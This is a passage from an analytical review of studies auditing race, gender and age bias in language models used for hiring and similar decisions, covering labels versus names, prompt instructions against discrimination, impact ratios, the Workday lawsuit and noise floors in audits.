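When the prompt stated the person's group, Claude 2.0 was more likely to say yes to women and non-binary people than to men, and to people of the four non-white races than to white people. It was less likely to say yes to people over 60. The gender and race patterns differ from those in the résumé experiments with employers. When Tamkin and colleagues rewrote the scenarios in other styles, the effects kept the same direction but were generally larger in an emotional style.

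The effects of race and of non-binary gender were smaller with names than with stated groups. The smaller effect for race in general is the stronger evidence that labels and names differ. For Black people, the effect was no longer statistically significant with names, but this is weaker evidence of a difference because two close estimates can fall on either side of the significance threshold. It also doesn't prove that the names had no effect.

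The names may explain part of the drop, since Claude 2.0 may not have recognized the race that some of them were meant to signal. Non-binary gender is especially hard to signal this way, because few names suggest it and people also write "they" when they don't know someone's gender. The version with names may therefore hardly have signaled this group at all. The pronoun "she" identifies a woman about as clearly as the word "female" does, which may be why the paper singles out race and non-binary gender, but not female gender, as the cases where an explicit label made more difference.

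Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that the raw effects of stating a person's group ran in the same direction in Llama 3.1 as in Claude 2.0, although none was clearly larger than the effect of rewording the prompt. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) extended the scenarios to GPT-6 models in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*.

### Telling the model not to discriminate

Tamkin and colleagues next tried to remove the effects by changing the prompt. In some versions, they told the model that it was important not to discriminate, repeating the word "really" up to four times. In others, they told it that affirmative action should not affect the decision, that it was illegal to consider demographic information, or that this information was there only because of a technical quirk. They also asked the model to think out loud about how to avoid discrimination before it answered.

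A model that answered yes for everybody would have a discrimination score of zero, but its decisions would be worthless. So the paper also reports how closely the decisions made with each instruction correlate with the original ones. Two instructions did well on both measures. One stated that discrimination was illegal, and the other told the model to ignore demographic information. Each lowered the average score to about 0.15 and kept a correlation of about 92% with the original decisions.

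A score of 0.15 is equivalent to raising a probability from 0.50 to about 0.54, or from 0.80 to about 0.82. This difference is small, but people take some gaps of this size seriously. In the 2022 experiment by Kline and colleagues, the gap between white and Black applicants at large American employers was 0.12 on the same scale, in the opposite direction.

The correlation also doesn't detect a shift that applies equally to everyone. If an instruction raised every person's log odds of approval by 1, the new decisions would correlate perfectly with the old ones, but the model would approve many more people. A perfect correlation isn't quite the right target either, because the original decisions include the discrimination that the instruction is supposed to remove. Similar instructions were less successful when Christian and Mazor tried them on GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5, and only partly removed the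 models' racial preferences.

Tamkin and colleagues do not report, in the main text or the appendices, what these instructions did in the version with names. This gap is serious because the published results fit two explanations. The instructions may have made Claude 2.0 more even-handed in general, or they may only have made it ignore words such as "Black" and "female", in which case they would not affect discrimination based on names.

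### The same scenarios in English and Dutch

Huijzer and Chen did test instructions on both kinds of signal. Huijzer did the research as an intern at UWV, the Dutch government agency for employment and social security. The two researchers removed American references from the scenarios, changing "Boston suburb" to "suburban area", for example. They translated the texts with Claude 3 and had a reviewer check the translations.

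They described people of six backgrounds (European-American, African-American, Mexican, Dutch, Turkish and Moroccan), two genders and three ages (25, 45 and 65). For each of these 36 profiles they wrote one prompt that stated the background and gender, and four that used a name instead. They got the names by asking GPT-4o for traditional ones from each group. With 70 scenarios, two languages and six sets of instructions, they had 151,200 prompts, which they gave to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

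Huijzer and Chen inserted the demographic details into fixed texts, so their prompts should not have the uneven wording that Christian and Mazor found. They kept the two scenarios in which "yes" is the bad outcome. Their regression resembles the original study's and also gives effects in log odds, here relative to a 65-year-old European-American man. It has no terms for combinations of background and gender, so it would miss a penalty that applied only to, say, Moroccan men.

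| Effect on log odds of a yes | GPT-3.5, English | GPT-3.5, Dutch | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American, stated | 0.157 | 0.380 | 0.327 | 0.407 |
| African-American, from name | 0.055 | 0.059 | 0.157 | 0.051 |
| Moroccan, stated | −0.087 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.218 |
| Moroccan, from name | −0.082 | −0.127 | 0.206 | 0.043 |
| Turkish, stated | −0.130 | −0.192 | −0.029 | 0.075 |
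| Turkish, from name | −0.054 | −0.132 | 0.069 | −0.027 |
| Female, stated | 0.194 | 0.274 | 0.107 | 0.094 |
| Female, from name | 0.043 | 0.140 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| Age 25, in prompts with labels | 0.186 | 0.151 | 0.235 | 0.229 |
| Age 25, in prompts with names | 0.141 | 0.060 | 0.248 | 0.133 |

The original finding holds for African-Americans and women in both models and both languages. The models favored these groups when the prompt stated the group, but less when it gave only a name. The effect of an African-American name was 13% to 48% of the effect of stating the group.

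Failure to recognize the names seems to be an incomplete explanation here. If it were the whole explanation, GPT-4o would have to recognize about 48% of the African-American names in English prompts but only 13% of the same names in Dutch ones. It may be less likely to treat a name as American in a Dutch text, but it had generated these names itself when Huijzer and Chen asked for African-American ones.

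The pattern does not extend to every group. GPT-3.5 disfavored people whom the prompt described as Turkish, so a general preference for minorities can't explain the results. Huijzer and Chen suggest that the developers' efforts against bias may have led to overcorrection. If so, the overcorrection seems to have benefited African-Americans far more than Turks. With GPT-4o in English, names had a more positive effect than labels for each of the other four backgrounds. For Moroccans, the coefficient rose from almost zero with the label to 0.206 with the names.

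One possible reason is the baseline. All these coefficients compare a group with European-Americans, who are represented by only four names per gender. With so few names, if GPT-4o happened to respond badly to just one or two of them, every other group could look noticeably better by comparison, even if its treatment of Moroccans and Turks stayed the same.

The age coefficients are also a reason for caution. They should have stayed about the same, because only the signals of background and gender changed between the two versions. For 25-year-olds, GPT-4o's coefficient hardly changed in English but fell from 0.229 to 0.133 in Dutch. For 45-year-olds, its English coefficient rose from 0.045 to 0.223. That unexplained change of 0.178 is slightly larger than the fall from 0.327 to 0.157 for African-Americans in the same model and language. The evidence for a difference between labels and names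 is therefore the agreement among the table's four columns, since no single column would be enough.

The paper also reports, somewhat confusingly, that African-American names had a statistically significant effect for GPT-4o in Dutch, where the coefficient is only 0.051, but not in English, where it is 0.157. It may have swapped the two languages. Huijzer and Chen acknowledge that they ran many tests and that a stricter correction for this would have been better.

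Most of the gaps are modest in percentage points because the models' probability of a yes was usually close to 0% or 100%. With stated groups in Dutch, GPT-4o's average probability of a yes was between 5% and 95% in only 10 of the 70 scenarios. In those ten, the probability was 19.5 points higher for African-Americans than for European-Americans, though this figure rests on few scenarios. Over all 70, the gap was 3.7 points with stated groups and 0.3 points with names.

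Huijzer and Chen also asked the models to summarize the scenarios instead of deciding them. They masked the demographic words in each summary and then asked the yes-or-no question about the masked text. If a model had described some groups more favorably, the summaries for those groups should have received more yeses. Whether the group was stated or signaled by a name, the only significant effect was for 25-year-olds in GPT-3.5's English summaries. So a model can favor a group in its decisions without describing that group's case more favorably.

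Another Dutch project, *A Dutch Benchmark to Assess Social Bias in LLMs* (Burema, Schuth and colleagues, 2026), deals only with hiring. It states applicants' gender and country of origin in one approach and uses first names in the other. All four models the researchers tested showed some bias, and all four were sensitive to the prompt's wording.

### Whether instructions work equally well on names

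Huijzer and Chen tried five instructions. One was a set of equality rules that required identical answers whatever the person's age, name, gender, race or ethnicity. Another was a warning that a biased decision could badly damage someone's life and career. In a third, the model was told to act as an expert in unbiased decisions. The other two combined the rules with this role, and the longest also included steps to follow, starting with picking out the relevant information. Huijzer and Chen measured success by the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring groups in each scenario.

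None of the five instructions came close to removing the gaps. The longest worked best and reduced the gap by about 27% on average. In English, all five reduced GPT-4o's gaps, but not all of them reduced GPT-3.5's.

The instructions shrank the gap by an average of 14.6% when the prompt stated the group and 8.9% when it used a name, so they appear to have been about three fifths as effective on names. The equality rules even mention names, so the model did not have to infer that a name might be a source of bias.

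The gap between the highest and lowest group is never negative, so chance will produce some gap even if the model has no bias. Chance probably makes up a larger share of the gap when group effects are small, as they mostly are with names. Suppose that labels produce a gap of 4 points and names a gap of 2, and that chance accounts for 1 point of each. An instruction that removes a third of the real bias will reduce the gap for labels from 4 points to 3, or by 25%, and the gap for names from 2 points to 1.67, or by 17%. The instruction will look about two thirds as effective on names, even though it removes the same share of the real bias in both cases.

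The figures from Huijzer and Chen are therefore consistent with instructions working less well on names than on labels, and with instructions working equally well on both. Each group's coefficients for labels and for names, with and without an instruction, would be better evidence. If an instruction halved the coefficient for the African-American label but left the one for African-American names unchanged, it would clearly be acting on the label.

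## Résumés that differ only in the name: from GPT-3.5 to the models of 2026

Most hiring audits of language models use names alone, so they can't compare the effect of a name with the effect of stating the person's group. Of these audits, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, by Zhenyu Gao, Wenxi Jiang and Yutong Yan, covers the most generations of models. It adapts the 2022 field experiment by Kline and colleagues to 14 models released between 2023 and 2026.

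### One word per applicant

Gao, Jiang and Yan invented four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real American postings for entry-level jobs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black first and last name and the other a distinctively white first and last name. The names came from the lists used in the two résumé field experiments.

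Each request told the model to act as a hiring manager and gave it one applicant's profile, along with the posting's firm, job title, location and date. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering the applicant a phone interview. The request didn't describe the job's duties or requirements, so the model had little basis for judging whether the applicant was suitable. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero. They also switched off the hidden reasoning that newer OpenAI models can do before answering, which an employer might well leave on.

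GPT-3.5, the oldest model, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs. In 953 pairs it advanced only the white applicant, and in 443 only the Black one. Statisticians call these 1,396 pairs discordant. The callback gap depends on them alone, because every other pair adds the same amount to both groups' totals:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points

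McNemar's test measures how easily chance could produce such an uneven split. If race made no difference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and about 698 pairs should go each way. With *b* for the white-only pairs and *c* for the Black-only pairs, the statistic is:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

The subtracted 1 is a small correction for the counts being whole numbers. Chance alone gives a value above 6.63 only one time in a hundred, so it is very unlikely to explain 185.6. The test treats all the pairs as independent, although four of them share each posting. Allowing for this, the researchers put the gap between 1.82 and 2.43 points with 95% confidence.

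They conclude that GPT-3.5's gap of 2.12 points was larger than the gap among human employers, which they give as 1.6 points. But the main estimate in the field experiment was 2.1 points, which would make the two about equal. In log odds, GPT-3.5's gap is roughly twice the employers', at about 0.26 compared with 0.12, because GPT-3.5 advanced about 91% of all applicants and the same gap in points is larger in log odds when rates are close to 100%. It rejected about 10% of the applicants with Black names and 8% of those with white names.

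### The thirteen later models

Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favored Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four had no significant gap in either direction. The gaps for two of the nine, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

The results for gender are similar. GPT-3.5 was the only model that significantly favored men, by 1.92 points. Ten of the 12 other models with gender results favored women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. In the table, positive gaps favor white applicants or men.

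| Model | Share advanced | Only white advanced | Only Black advanced | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
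| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |
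| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |

Llama 3.1 8B has the largest racial gap in percentage points, but its gap in log odds is only about 0.12, less than half of GPT-3.5's. Llama advanced 42% of applicants, and a given gap in log odds produces a larger percentage-point gap when the rate is near 50% than when it is near 100%.

GPT-5.4-mini gave the two applicants different answers in 1,775 pairs, more than GPT-3.5 did, but the differences almost canceled out. Its near-zero gap therefore doesn't mean that names made no difference. The model may have reacted to individual names in ways unrelated to race, or its answers may vary somewhat even when the request is identical, which can happen with commercially hosted models at a temperature of zero. The study reports no repeated requests that would settle which explanation is right.

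GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the researchers describe using the same postings and prompt for both. Something besides the names must have differed between the two runs. This doesn't invalidate the comparison within a pair, but it suggests that a model's exact gap could change with details the paper leaves out.

The later OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entries are small or cheap models, not the companies' flagships. The selection is reasonable, since an employer with thousands of résumés to screen may well choose a cheap model, but the results don't show how the strongest models of 2026 behave.

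### Earlier audits, and why they disagree

The audits of 2024 show a more complicated pattern than a preference for white names that later models reversed. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024) asked five models, without giving them a résumé, to write an email telling a named applicant the outcome of an application. The prompts didn't specify the outcome, so the model had to decide whether to accept or reject the applicant. Most prompts named the job, and some described the applicant as, for example, "somewhat qualified".

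The researchers collected more than two million emails for 300 first names. Within each model, the acceptance rates of the best-treated and worst-treated of six groups differed by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Hispanic men had the lowest acceptance rate in three of the five models, white women in Mistral 7B, and Hispanic women in Llama 2 70B. Names mattered most for borderline applicants. Mistral 7B accepted nearly all applicants described in the prompt as highly qualified and almost none described as unqualified. Among those described as "somewhat qualified", it accepted 52.8% of white men and 42.9% of white women.

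Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. A screening system can use these lists to rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. The researchers put different names on 554 résumés, ranked them with three models for jobs in nine occupations, and checked which names appeared in the top 10%. White names were significantly overrepresented in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%.

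These percentages count tests, so they don't show how large the advantage was. They also depend on how common the names are. To mirror the American population, Wilson and Caliskan first chose white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large body of text as the Black men's names. When they used white names as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed, and Black names led in 51.9% of the tests and white names in 22.2%. Matching the names by frequency is a better test of whether the models respond to race, though it gives a less realistic sample of applicants. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan's 2025 summary for the Brookings Institution, repeats the 85.1% figure but not the reversal.

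Gaebler and colleagues used the most complete applications, each with a résumé and an interview transcript. They took 801 of the Texas teaching applicants and made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders. Models rated each version from 1 to 5. They generally rated women slightly above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants slightly above white ones. According to the supplemental material, these differences amount to gaps of a few percentage points in the share of applicants hired.

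With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. It also persisted when they told the model to follow federal guidelines against discrimination, so this instruction did little to reduce the bias that came from names and pronouns.

The direction of a model's bias can depend on the question, even when the résumés are the same. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) put common male and female names on 120 real résumés and gave them to seven older models. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. But when asked what salary to offer, most of the models offered women less, although the difference across all industries was under three cents on the dollar. The researchers also tested gender-neutral names followed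 by "(she/her)" or "(he/him)". The models' tendency to rate women as better qualified was stronger with these pronouns than with gendered names, which fits the earlier evidence that more explicit signals have larger effects.

Differences between models can't explain all of the disagreement, because researchers have reached different results with GPT-3.5 alone:

| Audit | Task for GPT-3.5 | Race | Gender |
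|---|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | One-word decision on a short profile | White names ahead of Black by 2.12 points | Men ahead by 1.92 points |
| An and colleagues | Write an acceptance or rejection email | White and Black names within half a point | Women ahead in all three ethnic groups |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate a full teaching application | Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants ahead of white | Women ahead |
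| Huijzer and Chen, names in English | Yes or no in 70 scenarios | African-American names ahead by 0.055 log odds | Women ahead by 0.043 log odds |

Only the audit by Gao, Jiang and Yan found that GPT-3.5 favored men, and it found by far the clearest preference for white names over Black ones. The model version may matter, because OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times. Gaebler and colleagues used a version from January 2024, while Gao, Jiang and Yan date theirs to May 2023. The tasks also differ a great deal. A model given only a job title and a bare profile has less to go on besides the name than one given a full interview transcript. None of these audits varied the task and the version separately, so the cause is still unknown.

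### Did post-training cause the reversal?

After a language model learns to predict text, its developer trains it to follow instructions and behave acceptably, a stage called post-training. Gao, Jiang and Yan suggest that models pick up a preference for white names from their initial training text, that post-training around 2024 pushed them past neutrality, and that better methods have since brought them back toward it. OpenAI's models fit this account, with gaps of +2.12 for GPT-3.5, −0.61 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.14 for GPT-5.4-mini. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) also hypothesize that post-training plays a role.

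The hypothesis is plausible, but the 14-model audit is weak evidence for it. GPT-3.5 is the only model from 2023 in the audit, so anything peculiar to it looks like a feature of its generation. GPT-3.5 had also been post-trained, so the contrast would have to be between two kinds of post-training. Other models from 2023 don't fit the pattern. Claude 2.0 favored Black people and women when Tamkin and colleagues stated the person's group. Gaebler and colleagues found a general preference for women and minorities in a panel that included Claude 2 and Claude Instant.

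The return to neutrality is also hard to see in models from companies other than OpenAI. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the panel, has the second-largest gap in favor of Black names. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B within six months of each other, but their gaps are −3.01 and −0.16. Size may explain the difference, but so may many other changes between the two models.

Gao, Jiang and Yan also report that models that favor Black names tend to favor women, as would be expected if both preferences had a common cause such as post-training. In their figures, the correlation between the racial and gender gaps is about 0.31 across all 13 models but about −0.07 without GPT-3.5, so the other 12 models provide no evidence of a common cause.

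A better test would compare a model before and after post-training. Several developers publish both versions, and running the same 24,024 pairs through each would show whether the gap changes sign. Until someone does this, the audit supports only the claim that one model from 2023 favored white names on this task and 13 later ones did not.

The study also did not check what the models inferred from the names. The four models without a significant racial gap may treat applicants of different races equally, or they may not have linked many of the names to a race. Repeating the test with résumés that state the applicant's race would help distinguish between these explanations.

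### What an impact ratio measures

Regulators have mostly relied on a different measure. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires an independent "bias audit" of automated hiring tools. As Gaebler and colleagues describe the law, the auditor must publish an impact ratio for each race and gender category:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

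If a tool advances 30% of women and 24% of men, the ratio for men is 0.24 / 0.30, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio of 0.8 or lower is a warning sign.

GPT-3.5's treatment of Black names would pass this standard. It advanced about 90% of applicants with Black names and 92% of those with white names, a ratio of 0.98, even though the McNemar test shows that the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Claude 3 Haiku would fail on gender, because it advanced about 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of about 0.79. The rule measures a disparity relative to the selection rate, so it is much stricter on a selective tool than on one that advances nearly everyone.

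In practice, auditors calculate impact ratios from real applicants, whose qualifications may differ between groups. Suppose that 50% of female applicants and 40% of male applicants are qualified, and that a tool rejects everyone who is unqualified and advances every qualified man, but unfairly rejects one in five qualified women. It will then advance 40% of each group, and the impact ratio will be a perfect 1. A correspondence audit would catch this discrimination because it would submit the same qualified applicant as a man and as a woman. Conversely, a tool that applies the same standard to everyone will have a low ratio if one group has a smaller share of qualified applicants.

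Impact ratios also depend on the score an employer requires to pass an applicant. When Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the real applications and counted only the top score as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed at higher rates than white applicants. When they counted the top two scores, white applicants passed at higher rates. With a lower threshold, the rates were nearly equal. All these estimates were imprecise because the sample had 801 applicants. Their supplement reports that almost all of the 11 models they eventually tested could raise concerns under the four-fifths rule at some threshold.

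A correspondence audit misses discrimination based on anything the experimenter doesn't vary. If a tool deletes names and pronouns before scoring an application, an audit that swaps names will find no gap, even if the tool marks applicants down for a dialect or for a job held mostly by one group. When Gaebler and colleagues deleted names, pronouns and other obvious signals from the real applications, the impact ratios hardly changed. An impact ratio can therefore include the effects of implicit signals that nobody thought to test, but it can't show whether those effects are unfair.

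Under Local Law 144, a poor ratio is not in itself a violation, and an employer whose audit finds a disparity has no duty to act on it. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Only 19 audits appeared in the first six months. Wilson and Caliskan also criticize an exemption for firms that use the software alongside human decision-makers, who may defer to it.

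### The Workday lawsuit

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known American lawsuit over hiring software, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's recommendation system had a disparate impact by race, age and disability, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). A practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it to. A plaintiff can therefore rely on the kind of disparity that an impact ratio measures, without showing that the software responds to names.

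The court has not decided whether Workday's software discriminates. In May 2025 it let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants could join (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss claims under California law (Wiessner, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Reuters, 2026). According to The American Bazaar, she reasoned that state law could apply even to applicants outside California because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters in the state. In July she also denied Workday an immediate appeal on the age claims (Law360, case page for *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*).

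On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to reject wider classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Workday argues that employers made the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data from the case contain no ages. Missing data of this kind are a practical obstacle to calculating any impact ratio, which requires knowing each applicant's group. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

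## The same CV with a label or with a name

An auditor can compare a label with a name directly by adding each to a separate copy of the same CV. Ul Haq and colleagues did this in November 2026 with 572 real CVs, none of which gave the candidate's name. Each version added one line at the top, such as "Ethnicity: Asian" or "Name:" followed by a typically Asian name. Other versions used a label or a name to convey gender or region of origin.

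Four models scored the CVs. JEV, from TypeSafe AI, and Laya, an open alternative, are decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol are OpenAI models that write their answers. Decision models appeal to employers because they are cheap. A thousand calls cost $0.14 with JEV and $9.65 with GPT-6.1 Sol. All four answered the same questions about a candidate's skills, experience, seniority and education, and a formula turned the answers into a match score from 0 to 100. The questions did not tell the models to ignore gender or ethnicity.

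The CVs came from 11 occupations, and each competed for one job against the 40 to 64 others from its occupation. After editing a CV, the researchers re-scored only that one and kept its competitors' scores fixed. They report three measures:

score change = average of (score with the group's cue − score with the reference group's cue)

rank change = average of (rank of the unedited CV − rank of the edited CV)

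exclusion rate = share of the original top five who drop below fifth place after the edit

The reference groups are white people, men and North Americans. A positive rank change means that the CV moved up the list. These are the results for JEV, with asterisks marking statistically significant effects:

| Group | Score change, label | Score change, name | Rank change, label | Rank change, name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
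| White | reference | reference | −0.06 | −0.24* |
| Black | +0.20* | +0.24* | +0.17* | +0.03 |
| Asian | −0.02 | −0.11* | −0.07 | −0.38* |
| Hispanic | +0.09* | +0.18* | +0.04 | −0.06 |
| Male | reference | reference | −0.05 | −0.37* |
| Female | +0.12* | +0.16* | +0.13* | −0.12* |
| From North America | reference | reference | −0.13* | −0.17* |
| From Europe | +0.03 | −0.09* | −0.09 | −0.29* |
| From Africa | +0.37* | +0.11* | +0.24* | −0.04 |
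| From the Middle East | +0.15* | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.18* |
| From Asia | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.22* | −0.25* |

The label "Asian" had no detectable effect on the score, but Asian names lowered it by 0.11 points compared with white names. An audit that used only labels would have missed this. Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that names, more than labels, drive JEV's remaining bias. That holds for ethnicity and gender, where every name effect on the score is larger than the matching label effect, but not for origin. The label for Africa changed the score by 0.37 points, the largest change in the table, and African names had less than a third of that effect.

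The Asian result is also less certain than the asterisk suggests. The two estimates differ by only 0.09 points, and the paper doesn't test that difference. Stating that a candidate came from Asia left the score unchanged, which counts against the explanation that Asian names suggest a foreigner. A second set of Asian names, used to signal origin, lowered the score by only 0.06 points, which chance could explain. GPT-6 Luna generated all the names, and each CV received only two per group (four for Asian candidates), so the choice of names may matter.

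The paper's introduction also announces a test on the 70 yes-or-no scenarios of Tamkin and colleagues, but the paper reports no results from it.

### The effect of adding any name

Compared with the same CV without a name, Black names moved a CV up by only 0.03 places, but white names moved it down by 0.24 places. An applicant with a Black name therefore ranked 0.27 places above the same applicant with a white name.

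The rank change for a name has two parts, the effect of adding any name and the effect of adding that group's name. Using white names as the reference, the change for Asian names splits like this:

−0.38 = −0.24 + (−0.14)

Only the −0.14 is a difference between groups, and it amounts to about one place for every seven candidates. The −0.24 has little practical meaning because nearly all real applicants have names. Reading −0.38 as the penalty for being Asian would overstate it almost threefold.

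Exclusion rates need the same correction. JEV's highest rate, 8.2% of the shortlist, was for white names and for male names, the two reference groups. The rate for Black names was only 3.6%.

The correction reveals that Laya favored Black candidates when the CV stated their ethnicity but disfavored them when it gave only a name. The Black label moved candidates up by 1.84 places compared with the white label, while Black names moved them down by 0.46 places compared with white names. This shows that the direction of a bias can depend on the signal. However, Laya is a poor screening tool that could barely distinguish suitable candidates from unsuitable ones in a separate test, so its reversal is weak evidence about better models.

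### The noise floor

A model can give the same CV a different score on a second reading. To measure how much results vary when nothing demographic has changed (the noise floor), Ul Haq and colleagues scored the unedited CVs seven times. They averaged each CV's seven scores to get a reference shortlist of five per job, then counted how many of those five CVs were missing from each run's top five.

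| Model | Typical variation in a CV's score (standard deviation) | Shortlist changed by a rerun | Shortlist changed by a demographic edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 0.00 | 0% | 11.8% to 23.5% |
| JEV | 0.50 | 2.9% | 0% to 8.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.43 | 18.3% | 3.7% to 14.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.11 | 29.6% | 24.5% to 50.0% |

Adding the word "Asian" to GPT-6 Luna's shortlisted CVs removed half of them from the shortlist, but the white label removed 39%, and running the model again with no edits changed about 30%. Without those comparisons, an auditor could mistake the first result for severe discrimination. Neither GPT-6 model showed a statistically significant change in score or rank for any group.

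This doesn't show that the GPT-6 models are fair, because noise can hide a bias as well as imitate one. Suppose an auditor scores each of 572 CVs once with one label and once with another. Noise alone then gives the average difference a standard error of at least

√2 × 4.11 / √572 ≈ 0.24 points

for GPT-6 Luna, compared with about 0.03 for JEV. An effect usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant. A bias of 0.11 points would therefore be visible in JEV and invisible in GPT-6 Luna. Part of the reason JEV looks more biased than the GPT-6 models is that it is easier to measure.

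Demographic edits changed GPT-6.1 Sol's shortlist less than reruns did, probably because a rerun rescores every candidate while the test of an edit rescores only one. A noise floor is a fair comparison only if researchers build it the same way as the test.

Young and Matthews (2026) give a clear example of this problem in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* They asked models to assess patients in pain, and controlled the models' random choices with a seed, a number that makes those choices repeatable. When they repeated the same prompt with a new seed, Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.9% of pairs. When they changed the patient's stated race or sex but kept the seed, the decision changed in only 5.7% of pairs, apparently far below the 17.9% floor. When they changed the seed as well, the figure was 19.3%, slightly above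 the floor.

Rerunning is also not enough for a model like Laya, which always gives the same answer to the same text but a different one after almost any edit. Its reruns show no variation, so any change after a demographic edit looks like bias. The right comparison for such a model is the change caused by an edit unrelated to demographics.

Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) made that comparison with four older embedding models in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, which introduced the exclusion rate. They ranked résumés by similarity to job postings, then changed the candidate's first name to one typical of another race or gender. On average, nearly half of the résumés in the top five dropped out of it. But replacing a white woman's name with another white woman's name, equally common in a large body of text, removed about as many.

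The researchers also tested two edits that didn't change the names. One replaced ten random characters with neighboring ones on the keyboard, like typing errors, and the other replaced line breaks with spaces. Both usually changed the rankings less than a new name did, but removing the line breaks made Mistral's embedding model drop 73% of its top five, more than it dropped when the names changed.

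Not all the name effects are noise. If a model only reacts to any new name, changing male names to female and female names to male should exclude about the same share of candidates. Mistral's model excluded 63% of its top five when male names became female, but only 28% when female names became male. Averaging the two figures would hide this difference. Swapping names within a group measures how unstable a ranking is, while the difference between male-to-female and female-to-male swaps is better evidence of which group the model favors.

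Seshadri and colleagues also strengthened the signal by adding awards, clubs and volunteering that reflected the candidate's background, some of which stated the group outright. Exclusions rose by 16.4 percentage points for changes from white to Black and by 2.9 points for changes from Black to white. Longer edits should make rankings less stable in both directions, so instability alone does not easily explain the difference.

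### Deleting the label and keeping the name

Many employers could remove a gender or ethnicity field from their forms, but would find it harder to remove every name. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, tested the effect of removing the gender field. Twenty models chose between two people in 12 situations where the chosen person would benefit, such as a promotion, a mortgage application or university admission. Each person had a name, a gender field and a document, such as an application letter. Every pair appeared twice, with the genders swapped the second time, so neither gender had the better documents overall.

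When the CVs had both a name and a gender field, the models chose the woman in 56.4% of about 24,000 decisions. After Rozado deleted the field but kept the names, they chose her in 54.1%, so the preference beyond an even split fell by about a third, from 6.4 points to 4.1. First names usually make gender obvious, so the field added little information. The larger preference with the field suggests that stating a gender has an effect beyond supplying that information.

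The experiment can't show how much a label alone affects the preference, because Rozado never tested the field without the names. If either cue alone is enough to produce most of the preference, removing just one will always seem to have little effect.

The results for ethnicity were different. With both a name and an ethnicity field, the models chose white candidates very slightly less often than others. Without the field, they chose each group about equally often. This may be because the models didn't recognize race from many of the names, since Rozado drew on the most common names in each group. An employer whose applicants have more distinctive names could get a different result from removing the field.

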